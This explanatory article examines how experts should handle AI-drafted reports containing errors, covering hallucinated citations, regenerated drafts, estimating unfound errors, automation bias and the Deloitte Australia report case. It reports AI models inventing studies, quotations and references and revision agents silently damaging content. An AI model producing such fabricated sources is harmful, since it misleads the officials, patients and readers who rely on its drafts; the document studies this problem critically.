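# Repairing or regenerating AI-drafted work after an expert finds errors

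## What are the options when an expert finds errors in an AI draft?

Many professionals now use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write first drafts of policy analyses, legal briefs and research reports. When an expert reviews a draft and finds errors, they can repair the parts that are wrong and keep the rest, or discard the draft and have the work done again. Either way, someone has to decide how much of the result to check.

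Suppose a health ministry has a model write an analysis of its nurse shortage. The draft contains 40 checkable claims: figures, dates, and findings attributed to studies. An economist at the ministry checks 10 of them and finds 3 wrong. One is a vacancy rate that differs from the official statistics, another relies on a study that does not exist, and the third cites a real study for a result that the study does not contain. Nobody has checked the remaining 30 claims.

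Real cases come close to this. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors, in which the consultancy Deloitte cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments. Forty claims is not a large number, either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts the web links in reports by two research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. OpenAI's agent averaged 41 links per question and Google's averaged 113.

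### Five remedies and two decisions

The economist can do any of the following:

1. Patch the three wrong claims and leave everything else alone.
2. Patch the three claims and check the other 30, patching whatever else turns out to be wrong.
3. Give the model the draft with notes on the errors and have it revise.
4. Regenerate: give the model the task again, perhaps with better instructions or sources, without showing it the old draft.
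5. Redo the work from sources, so that a person builds the analysis from the statistics and studies themselves and does not use the draft.

This list mixes two decisions: what to do with the text, and how much of the resulting text to check. The economist faces the second decision whichever remedy they choose. Someone who regenerates the analysis and sends it straight to the minister has chosen a remedy but skipped the checking. The table shows how the two decisions combine.

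| What happens to the text | If nobody checks further | If someone checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| Patch three claims | 7 claims confirmed, 3 corrected, 30 unread | All 40 claims checked |
| Model revises with notes | Earlier checks hold only where claim and source stayed the same | All claims in the revised draft checked |
| Regenerate | No claim in the new draft checked | All claims in the new draft checked, however many it has |
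| Redo from sources | The writer has seen a source for each claim, but no second person has | A second person has checked the writer's work |

Between the columns lies the partial check, which is what the economist did in the first place.

The expert can ask the model to revise its draft, but some systems write a new one instead. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes an open-source agent, LC-ODR, that plans, searches and writes all over again on every turn, so the economist who asked it for three small edits would get a new report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) sent feedback to five research agents. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes, but they also damaged 16–28% of the content that the earlier version had covered, and their citations got worse.

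Models that edit a file directly can also damage it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 edits to work documents. Even the three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted about a quarter of the content by the end, through sparse but severe errors that were not apparent from the text. Twenty edits is many more than one round of notes would involve, and after two edits the same three models still scored between 94 and 97 out of 100 for fidelity to the original. The economist still can't assume that a revision left the seven confirmed claims intact.

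The economist also has to decide how much of the draft to rework. If the three errors sit in unrelated paragraphs, it makes sense to correct each claim separately. If all three come from the section on costs, the economist might discard that section and keep the others. If the ministry wanted to know why nurses leave, but the draft is about how to recruit them, the whole analysis needs reworking, even if every claim in it is true. Organisations do sometimes reject a whole document. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG withdrew an entire report on AI agents after several organisations, including UBS and Britain's NHS, said its claims about them were untrue. After a withdrawal, someone still has to choose between regenerating the report, redoing it from sources and dropping the project.

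### Where the draft and its inventions come from

A language model writes a draft one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the request, any documents supplied and the words already written. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. No step in this loop checks whether a finished sentence is true. A research agent adds searching. In LC-ODR, one component plans the work, others search the web and condense what they find, and a last one writes the report. That last component uses the same loop, so it can still invent claims, though good search results make this less likely.

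In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace invented facts to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a person's birthday appeared only once in the training text, or never, the model has little information about it beyond what a date looks like. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this first stage, even if the training text contains no errors.

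The later stage ought to teach the model to admit ignorance. But most tests that developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, a blank or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Newer models still guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give a correct one. In September 2026 the rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

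Convincing references are especially easy to invent because they follow a regular format of surnames, year, title and journal. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder looked up 636 references written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were wholly fabricated, often with real authors attached to made-up titles. An expert who recognises the names may well not check further.

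Web search has reduced the problem but not ended it. Across ten models and agents, since superseded, Rao and colleagues found that 3–13% of cited links were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, which suggests that the pages never existed. The rate was 10.7% for the two research agents and 4.8% for the simpler models with search. Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the linked pages supported the claims, so their check would have missed the economist's study, which was real but misquoted.

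Invented references mostly turn up in documents that look sound, so a draft with many good references can still contain a bad one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that four large collections would take in 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Few papers had mostly invented references. In PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 1.43 percentage points over the period, while the share with half or more untraceable rose by only 0.018 points.

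### Why a second run gives a different draft

The software usually picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and one different word early on can change the rest of the text. Turning off the randomness does not entirely prevent this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though the software always took the most likely token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

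The cause was that servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, sometimes enough to change a close choice between two tokens. Once the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the starting number for the software's random choices, would not have been enough, because the seed doesn't affect batching.

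Reports from a research agent differ by much more than "Queens". Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. The reports ran to about 5,300 words and 79 cited pages each. They compared every pair of reports. In the typical pair, about 12% of the named things that appeared in either report, such as organisations, products and techniques, appeared in both. For cited pages, the overlap was just over 1%. The typical pair cited the same page for the same named thing in 4 cases out of 678.

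These figures come from one system and one question, and they may understate how much the reports agreed in substance, because two different pages can support the same fact. States and hacker groups, of which there are few, recurred fairly often, while software products and techniques hardly did. If the same pattern holds for the nurse analysis, a regenerated draft will mention the same ministry and unions but cite other studies about them. Most of the economist's seven confirmed claims may be missing from it.

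### Anchoring, automation bias and the independent check

Any expert who works from an existing draft is prone to anchoring, which means their judgments stay closer to an answer they have already seen than the evidence warrants. Someone who hears a friend guess that a jar holds 300 sweets will tend to guess nearer to 300 than they would have alone. For the economist, the anchor might be the draft's vacancy rate or its whole outline.

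Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. For example, a driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign. An anchored person may look at the evidence but adjust too little, whereas a person with automation bias either doesn't look or looks and still defers to the machine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had planted errors in 12 of 40 cases, far more than a system in clinical use would make, so the figures show that experts are susceptible but provide little evidence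 about daily practice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from AI.

A check is independent if its result does not depend on what the draft says or what another checker found. When two shop assistants count the same till, the second count is independent if the second assistant has not seen the first one's total. The economist makes an independent check by finding the vacancy rate in the official statistics before turning to the draft, but not by asking the model whether its figure is right.

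### The case for each side

Patching the draft preserves the economist's earlier checks, since the seven confirmed claims stay confirmed as long as nobody changes them. The economist has only three new sentences to write from the sources, and can set them beside the old ones so that a colleague sees at once what changed. If there is time to check the other 30 claims, those checks add to the earlier ones because the rest of the text hasn't changed. The drawback is that patching also keeps everything unexamined, including an unknown number of errors among those 30 claims. It also keeps the draft's framing of the problem, and an expert who fixes sentences one by one can finish without ever asking whether the analysis answers the right question.

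Regeneration makes most sense when the serious problem is that the draft addresses the wrong question, such as analyzing recruitment when the economist needs to know why nurses leave. Patching cannot fix that, but a fresh run with a corrected request can, and a model that never sees the old outline will not be influenced by it. Producing the new text takes the economist very little time, but checking it takes a lot, because most of the ten checks already made concern sentences that no longer exist. The new draft also contains its own invented claims, as when DeepSeek-V3 replaced one wrong birthday with another. The economist can reuse some of the verified work by giving the model the seven confirmed claims and their sources, but would then have to check that it copied them correctly.

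## What does a found error say about the errors not yet found?

The economist at the health ministry found 3 wrong claims among the 10 they checked. If the other 30 claims went wrong at the same rate, 9 more errors remain in the draft. Whether the rate is the same depends on what caused the three errors.

### Slips and symptoms

Some errors are slips, such as when the model has the right table but writes 8.4% instead of 4.8%. A slip spoils one claim and is almost no evidence that other claims are wrong. Other errors have a cause that affects the whole draft. If nobody gave the model the regional statistics, it may have made up a vacancy rate for every region. If it counted midwives as nurses, every headcount may be too high. If it wrote its claims first and then produced references to fit them, any reference in the draft may be invented or misused.

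To find out whether an error is isolated, the economist can work out what might have caused it and then check a few other claims that the same cause would have affected. If one headcount wrongly includes midwives, for example, the economist can check whether the others do too. A misread instruction is easy to miss because the wrong figures are all consistent with one another.

A calculation with made-up rates illustrates how much the kind of error matters. Suppose that in one draft out of five, the model wrote its references to fit its claims. Slips affect 2% of claims in every draft. Bad references affect 2% of claims in an ordinary draft and 30% in a draft with fitted references. The 30 claims that the economist won't get to therefore contain an average of 1.2 errors in an ordinary draft and 9.6 in a draft with fitted references. Before checking anything, the economist should expect 0.8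 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 9.6, or about 2.9 errors, in those 30 claims.

Now the economist checks one claim and finds two digits swapped. Slips are equally common in both kinds of draft, so the estimate stays at 2.9. Suppose the claim instead cites a study that does not exist. Such errors are 15 times as common in drafts with fitted references, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds that this is such a draft by 15. Odds of 1 to 4 become 15 to 4, a probability of 79%, and the expected number of errors rises to 7.8.

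Sound claims are evidence too. A claim turns out to be sound 96% of the time in an ordinary draft and 68% of the time in one with fitted references, so each sound claim lowers by about 30% the odds that the draft has fitted references.

| What the economist has found | Chance that the references were fitted | Expected errors in the 30 unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing checked yet | 20% | 2.9 |
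| One claim checked: a slip | 20% | 2.9 |
| One claim checked: a nonexistent study | 79% | 7.8 |
| Ten checked: one nonexistent study, nine sound claims | 14% | 2.4 |
| Ten checked: one slip, two bad references, seven sound claims | 83% | 8.2 |

The last row is the economist's own case, if the wrong vacancy rate was a slip. The answer is close to the simple estimate of 9, but most of the errors should be in the references, so the economist should spend the next hour checking those. The fourth row shows that one invented study is not enough reason to reject a draft if the economist has checked nine other claims and found them sound. The results also depend on the starting figure of one in five. Zhao and colleagues found that few scientific papers had mostly invented references, which is a reason not to set that figure too high.

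### Do errors cluster?

Software engineers have long taken a found fault as a sign of others nearby. In *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), Glenford Myers advised testers to expect more errors in whichever part of a program had already produced the most. Later measurements supported the idea that faults cluster. *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) studied two releases of a telecommunications system and reported that 20% of its modules contained about 60% of the faults that testers found before release. *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems* (Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell, 2005) used facts such as a file's size, recent changes and past faults to pick the 20% of files most likely to be faulty. Those files held 83% of the faults on average.

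Another of Fenton and Ohlsson's findings complicates Myers's advice. In one release, 93% of the faults found in testing were in modules that then had no faults in use, and in the next release 77% were. One likely reason is that testers had worked hardest on those modules and had removed most of their faults. A cluster of found errors is therefore a reason to check the neighbouring claims that nobody has looked at, but a section that someone has already checked line by line may be the cleanest part of the draft, however many errors it had.

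Errors in an AI draft may also cluster by cause instead of position. Invented references, for example, can form one cluster even when they are spread over every chapter.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

If two people check the same draft separately, the overlap between their lists of errors gives an estimate of how many errors neither found. This method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake. *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (Eick et al., 1992) brought the method to software inspection, in which several people read a design or code to look for faults.

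Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 6 of the first reviewer's 12, so they seem to catch about half of all errors. If their 10 errors are half of the total, the total is 20. Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 are left. In general, if the reviewers find n1 and n2 errors and m of them are the same, the estimated total is n1 × n2 / m.

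If the second reviewer works from a copy with the first reviewer's marks on it, those marks guide their reading. They still report 10 errors, but 9 are already on the first list. The estimated total falls to 12 × 10 / 9, or about 13. The two reviewers have found 13 different errors between them, so by this estimate none are left. If the draft had 20 errors, 7 are still in it. Seeing the marks reduces both the number of new errors the second reviewer finds and the estimate of how many remain, so it matters how an organisation keeps its reviewers apart, which a later section covers.

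The formula also works only if the text stays the same between the two readings and both reviewers read all of it. If one checks the figures and the other checks the references, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. They also have to agree on what counts as an error and on when two marks refer to the same one. They may differ in skill, but each must be about as likely to catch one error as another.

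AI drafts are likely to break that last condition. A reviewer can spot an invented study with a one-minute search, but has to read a real study to discover that it does not contain what the draft cites it for. Suppose a draft has 10 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 10 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each of two reviewers finds 10 errors, and about 8 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then estimates a total of about 12 errors instead of 20, missing most of the hard ones even though the reviewers worked separately.

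The simple formula also tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. The usual correction, published by Douglas Chapman in 1951, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For the first example this gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. The standard error is about 3, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 16 errors already found to about 25.

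In tests on software inspections, capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects tended to be too low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) compared estimates with the actual number of defects in real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. The paper recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) simulated inspections by just two people. The version that worked best allowed the two to differ in skill. Using it to decide when to inspect again led to better decisions than never inspecting again. *Capture–Recapture in Software Inspections After 10 Years Research* (Petersson and colleagues,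 2004) reviewed this research and found many evaluations of the method but little experience of using it in practice.

When two people check a brief, the estimate works best as a warning. If both read everything but their lists of errors barely overlap, many errors probably remain. If the lists match closely, the reviewers may have found nearly everything, or only the easy errors.

### The Deloitte Australia report

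In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and computer system that penalise jobseekers on benefits who do not meet their obligations. The system can give them demerit points and suspend or cancel their payments. The contract was worth A$440,000, and Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

Three days earlier, an official had sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems in the draft, according to documents released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) under freedom-of-information law. Eleven footnotes had broken links. These were all slips, and the department later confirmed that the linked works were real. The works it later failed to find had no links, so nobody could have caught them by clicking.

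Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book and concluded at once that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion document from June, cited the same book in its second footnote.

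On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four suspect works: two books under Crawford's name, an article by Carolyn Adams, and an article by Terry Carney with the wrong title. Deloitte replied to the department that evening, saying that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance of the report. It supplied corrections for eleven footnotes. Six of these had cited one of the nonexistent Crawford books, at various page numbers. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same real chapter, co-written by Crawford, and gave no page numbers. It replaced the nonexistent Adams article on lessons from the social security system with a real one by Adams about the structure of the office of Australia's information commissioner.

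Five days later the journalist reported errors in the main text to the department. The report misspelled a judge's name and quoted the judge from two paragraphs, 25 and 26, that do not exist in the court order. The case was *Amato v Commonwealth*, a challenge to "Robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that had wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. In three places the report gave it the reference number of an unrelated migration case. The department's own check of the footnotes, in the same Department of Employment and Workplace Relations documents, lists ten more works that officials could not find, though a few may be real but unpublished. Deloitte's first patch had covered only the works that the journalist had asked about.

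In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) told Australia's finance department that, just before issuing the report, the team had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the team had supplied its full source list and draft footnotes. Reviewers had corrected some of the resulting errors and missed others. Deloitte had first treated the errors as a handful of slips, although their cause had acted on every citation.

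Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that nobody had told the department that AI was the cause. Rishniw (2025) also warned that the citation errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations", and asked for the last instalment of the fee back. The Greens (2025), an Australian political party, reported that Deloitte refunded A$97,587, a little over a fifth of the total fee.

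Deloitte then reviewed the whole report under the direction of its chief risk officer. The revised version, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), is dated 26 September and has corrected footnotes, a new reference list, a rewritten summary of the Amato case and many small edits to the prose. It also discloses that the team had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help compare the system's code with its requirements, which the department had agreed to beforehand. According to a note at the front, the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that a department spokesman also said the substance of the review was retained.

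On 14 October, Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* new citation errors in the revised version, and two academics whose work it cited questioned whether that work was relevant. The same day, the head of Deloitte's Australian firm apologised to the department in a letter accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

### Repairing the citation or repairing the claim

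Rudge objected that Deloitte's corrections often replaced one fake reference with several real ones. In NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*, Rudge puts the number at "five, six, even seven or eight" and argues that the original claim was therefore never based on any particular source.

Comparing the footnotes gives this some support. The July report cited the nonexistent Crawford book for a passage on why officials should be able to trace automated decisions back to the law. In August Deloitte proposed replacing the book with one chapter, but the corresponding footnote in the September version lists five works. If the AI tool had only garbled an entry from Deloitte's source list, the firm could have looked up the entry and restored it. That may well have happened with the Carney article, which was cited with the right author, journal,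 year and issue but the wrong title. It seems unlikely with the Crawford book, because Deloitte gave two different sets of replacements for it in five weeks.

Still, Rudge's argument doesn't show that the passage about tracing decisions is wrong. The extra references suggest that nobody wrote it from a particular source, although a firm under public scrutiny might also add references to be safe. The passage is so general that many works would support it, and it may well be true.

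Deloitte's statement that its findings were unaffected is believable for some parts of the report and much less so for others. The central findings came from interviews, internal documents and the system's code. For example, Deloitte tested 368 of the system's rules and judged only 83 to be fully implemented and grounded in law or policy, a count that doesn't depend on any law book. But the report also compares the framework with good regulatory practice elsewhere, and the evidence for that comparison is academic literature. If a source in those chapters does not exist, part of the evidence is missing. The statement alone also can't settle the matter, because a conclusion that stays the same after a source is removed either has other evidence to support it or never had any.

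In the interview with Tadros and Karp, Rudge said that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. The fake references are weak evidence for that claim, because they came from tools the team used at the end to format citations. The code analysis used a separate set-up, alongside interviews and a manual code review. Someone would have to check that analysis directly to know how good it was.

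The main text of the September version contains errors unrelated to fake references. Deloitte reports that 192,915 people received demerit points over three months, "or 48,228 per month". The monthly figure is the total divided by four; the correct average is 64,305. The figure for payment suspensions has the same mistake. Neither error affects the recommendations, but both remained after a review of the whole report.

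The revision may also have damaged at least one good footnote. The July report appears to have correctly cited a public statement by the department's secretary about faults in the system. In the revised version, the footnote for that statement instead lists six academic works, including one from 1992 and two from 2003, long before the system existed.

To repair a citation, someone looks for a real work to support the existing sentence. To repair the claim, they set the sentence aside, examine the evidence, and then keep, change or delete the sentence. The two repairs differ partly because someone looking for support for a finished sentence will usually find some, especially in a large literature, and will pass over studies with contrary findings. Deloitte came closer to repairing the claim in the Amato case, where it removed the invented quotation, rewrote the summary and quoted what the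 judge had written. Lawyers faced the same choice when they corrected court filings that contained invented citations.

The economist faces this problem with the study that does not exist. Suppose the draft cites it for the claim that most nurses who leave do so because of pay. A quick search will turn up a real paper on nurses' pay to cite instead, and the footnote will then pass a check that its source exists. If the economist looks up the ministry's exit surveys instead, they may learn that pay comes third, after workload and shift patterns. Then the claim and any recommendation that relied on it have to change.

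## How well do experts correct a draft that is already in front of them?

An expert who patches a draft can correct only the errors they notice. Several research teams have measured how many errors people catch by giving them machine drafts, some with planted errors, and recording what they changed. Much of this work comes from medicine. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which clinicians then edit and send.

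Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, as summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained an error. One misspelt the name of a drug, and another gave out-of-date advice on Covid vaccination. A third did not address the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave advice for a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

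On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and at least 13 missed any given one. Only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35–45% of the physicians sent it unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

If at least 65% of the physicians missed the error in a draft and at most 45% sent that draft untouched, then at least a fifth of them edited it without fixing the error. A colleague who sees tracked changes throughout the nurse analysis therefore can't assume that the economist checked the unchanged sentences.

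The experiment was a simulation with no real patients. Every message came with a draft, so nobody knows how many of these physicians would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

Errors get past an editor in three ways. The editor may not notice a wrong statement. They may fix an error but keep the draft's way of framing the subject. Or the draft may leave something out, so there is no wrong sentence to notice.

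### Not noticing an error

Some errors are much easier to spot than others. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 people who had never written audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Each participant described five videos of about two minutes: one from scratch, two by editing a rough AI draft and two by editing a better one. The model wrote the rough drafts from only the instruction "describe the scene". For the better ones, it also had professional guidelines, the soundtrack and its own descriptions of earlier scenes.

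Participants kept most of the better drafts, including some errors. By the study's measure, which counts both wording and timing, AI accounted for 93% of the finished descriptions, compared with 67% when people edited the rough drafts. One of the better drafts, for an origami video, gave a turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only 1 of 13 editors corrected it. But editors of the same video did correct a draft that called a horizontal fold diagonal. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft misidentified which part of a nerve cell was circled, and 2 of 15 editors changed the sentence. The participants were novices, but they could have caught the wrong angle without training if they had doubted the number and checked the video again.

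Experts also catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and said how far they agreed with an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the planted errors that were 2 points off, 41% of those 3 points off and 55% of those 4 points off. If the official vacancy rate is 4.8%, the economist might well notice a figure of 48% in the draft but miss one of 5.1%.

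Readable prose may also make people edit less. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues paid 297 people with a background in computing to edit three abstracts each of published computer science papers. Some abstracts were the human-written originals, and others were versions by GPT-4o. Editors could earn a bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted the result. Editors who did not know where an abstract came from changed the AI versions less than the human ones, often because they found the AI versions more readable.

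Editors who knew the source of each abstract changed the AI-written and human-written ones by similar amounts, mainly because they edited the human-written ones less than editors who didn't know the source. Knowing that AI had written an abstract made little difference to how much editors changed it. The experiment measured how much editors changed, not how many errors they corrected, so the lighter editing was not necessarily a mistake. Reviewers were about as likely to accept an abstract whether the editor had started from an AI-written or a human-written version.

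*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the mammogram experiment described earlier, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions instead of using a real product. The suggestions for the first 10 of the 50 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before the wrong ones began. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment could compare accuracy with wrong advice only to accuracy with correct advice. The radiologists would probably have scored lower with no advice than with correct advice, so wrong advice probably did less harm than the difference suggests.

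A later experiment did include readings without AI, and its most experienced readers resisted the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers read 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, but together with the mammogram results they suggest that expertise gives some protection against AI errors, and that the amount depends on the task.

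### Fixing the fault and keeping the framing

Someone who notices a problem in a draft may still keep the draft's wording when fixing it. One of Do and colleagues' participants, working on a clip from the animated film *Tangled*, saw that the draft had left out an important action and added that "the woman" was hiding. The woman is Rapunzel, the heroine, but the draft never used her name, and the participant followed it.

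The physicians in Biro's experiment may have done something similar with more at stake. Fifteen of the 20 missed the child's ketoacidosis. At most 9 sent that draft unedited, so at least 6 of the 15 edited it and still sent advice about a stomach bug. The results don't show whether any of them doubted the diagnosis. Deloitte did know that the law book was invented when it first corrected its Australian report, but it replaced the footnote and kept the sentence.

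Hazra and colleagues also interviewed some of their editors, who described simplifying the AI abstracts but restructuring the human-written ones to change the emphasis. The editors may have accepted the AI's structure because it was already there, or because it was good.

People sometimes change a draft's whole approach. When participants in Do and colleagues' study revised a sentence, the most common change was a major rewrite (46% of revised sentences in the rough drafts and 34% in the better ones). For the cooking videos, several editors turned descriptions of somebody frying food into instructions that a viewer could follow. They knew what a cooking video is for, and a neutral description didn't serve that purpose. An economist who knows what the minister has to decide is in a similar position.

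But thorough rewriting can introduce errors. One draft mentioned fritters with chili sauce, a detail the model had taken from the video's YouTube description. The editors could not see that description, and one of them changed the chili sauce to ketchup.

There is less evidence for this failure than for the other two. None of these studies gave editors a draft with a deliberately wrong framing and counted how many replaced it, and the *Tangled* example is one sentence by one person.

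### Missing what the draft leaves out

One of the cooking videos displays an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both AI drafts omitted it. Of the 16 people who described that video from scratch, 14 included the baking powder. Of the 8 who edited the better draft, 5 added it, but only 1 of the 6 who edited the rough draft did.

With so few people, the gap between 5 of 8 and 14 of 16 could easily be chance. The 1 of 6 result is hard to explain by chance, but it comes from a single instruction in a single video. Do and colleagues point out that people with the rough draft had far more to correct, which may have left them less attention for what was missing. If so, another reason not to patch a draft with many visible errors is that fixing them distracts the editor from the gaps.

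Drafts can also help people notice things. Eight of the 30 participants said the AI text had pointed them to visual details they might otherwise have missed. Another participant preferred to work without it, to avoid "bias for observation".

Radiologists face a version of this problem when AI marks suspicious areas on a scan and leaves the rest unmarked. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The typical reader caught 71% of the cancers the AI had failed to mark when working alone, but only 39% when shown the AI's prompts. The readers may have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was nothing to find. The study was small, and its test set contained many more AI errors than a clinic would see.

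Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, looked for omissions in everyday practice. They took 1,570 AI drafts from Stanford Health Care and had another model label the errors, guided by similar messages that clinicians had answered in the past. The 132 drafts that clinicians had used contained an average of 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the 1,438 they had discarded. Discarded drafts were more likely to have the wrong patient name in the greeting, include another patient's data or leave the question half answered.

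Some subtler faults, such as not directing a patient to urgent care or not explaining what to do if symptoms got worse, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the drafts that clinicians used. Chen and colleagues had expected this. Anyone who reads the message can see a wrong name, but a clinician will notice a missing warning only by looking beyond the patient's question and considering what else could be going on.

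That explanation is plausible, but these numbers barely support it. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, and the largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, which is one or two errors at most. The labels were also unreliable. A physician checked 100 messages, and the model's list of errors exactly matched the physician's in half of them. The study also counted errors in the AI's draft, so a clinician may have added the missing warning before sending the reply. The overall difference between 0.27 and 0.69 is much larger and suggests clinicians are fairly good at telling a poor draft from a decent one.

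Omissions seem to be common in AI-written medical notes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It reports invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the inventions, 44% could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. The review also reports that AI left out less than clinicians did in direct comparisons, so redoing the work by hand does not guarantee a more complete result.

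A second model may not find the gaps either. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI models and two commercial review tools. Together the systems caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the missed errors by deleting information.

The draft the economist is checking might omit shift patterns, the second most important reason for leaving. If it attributes departures to pay, housing and childcare, and supports all three with real studies, each of its claims can still pass a check.

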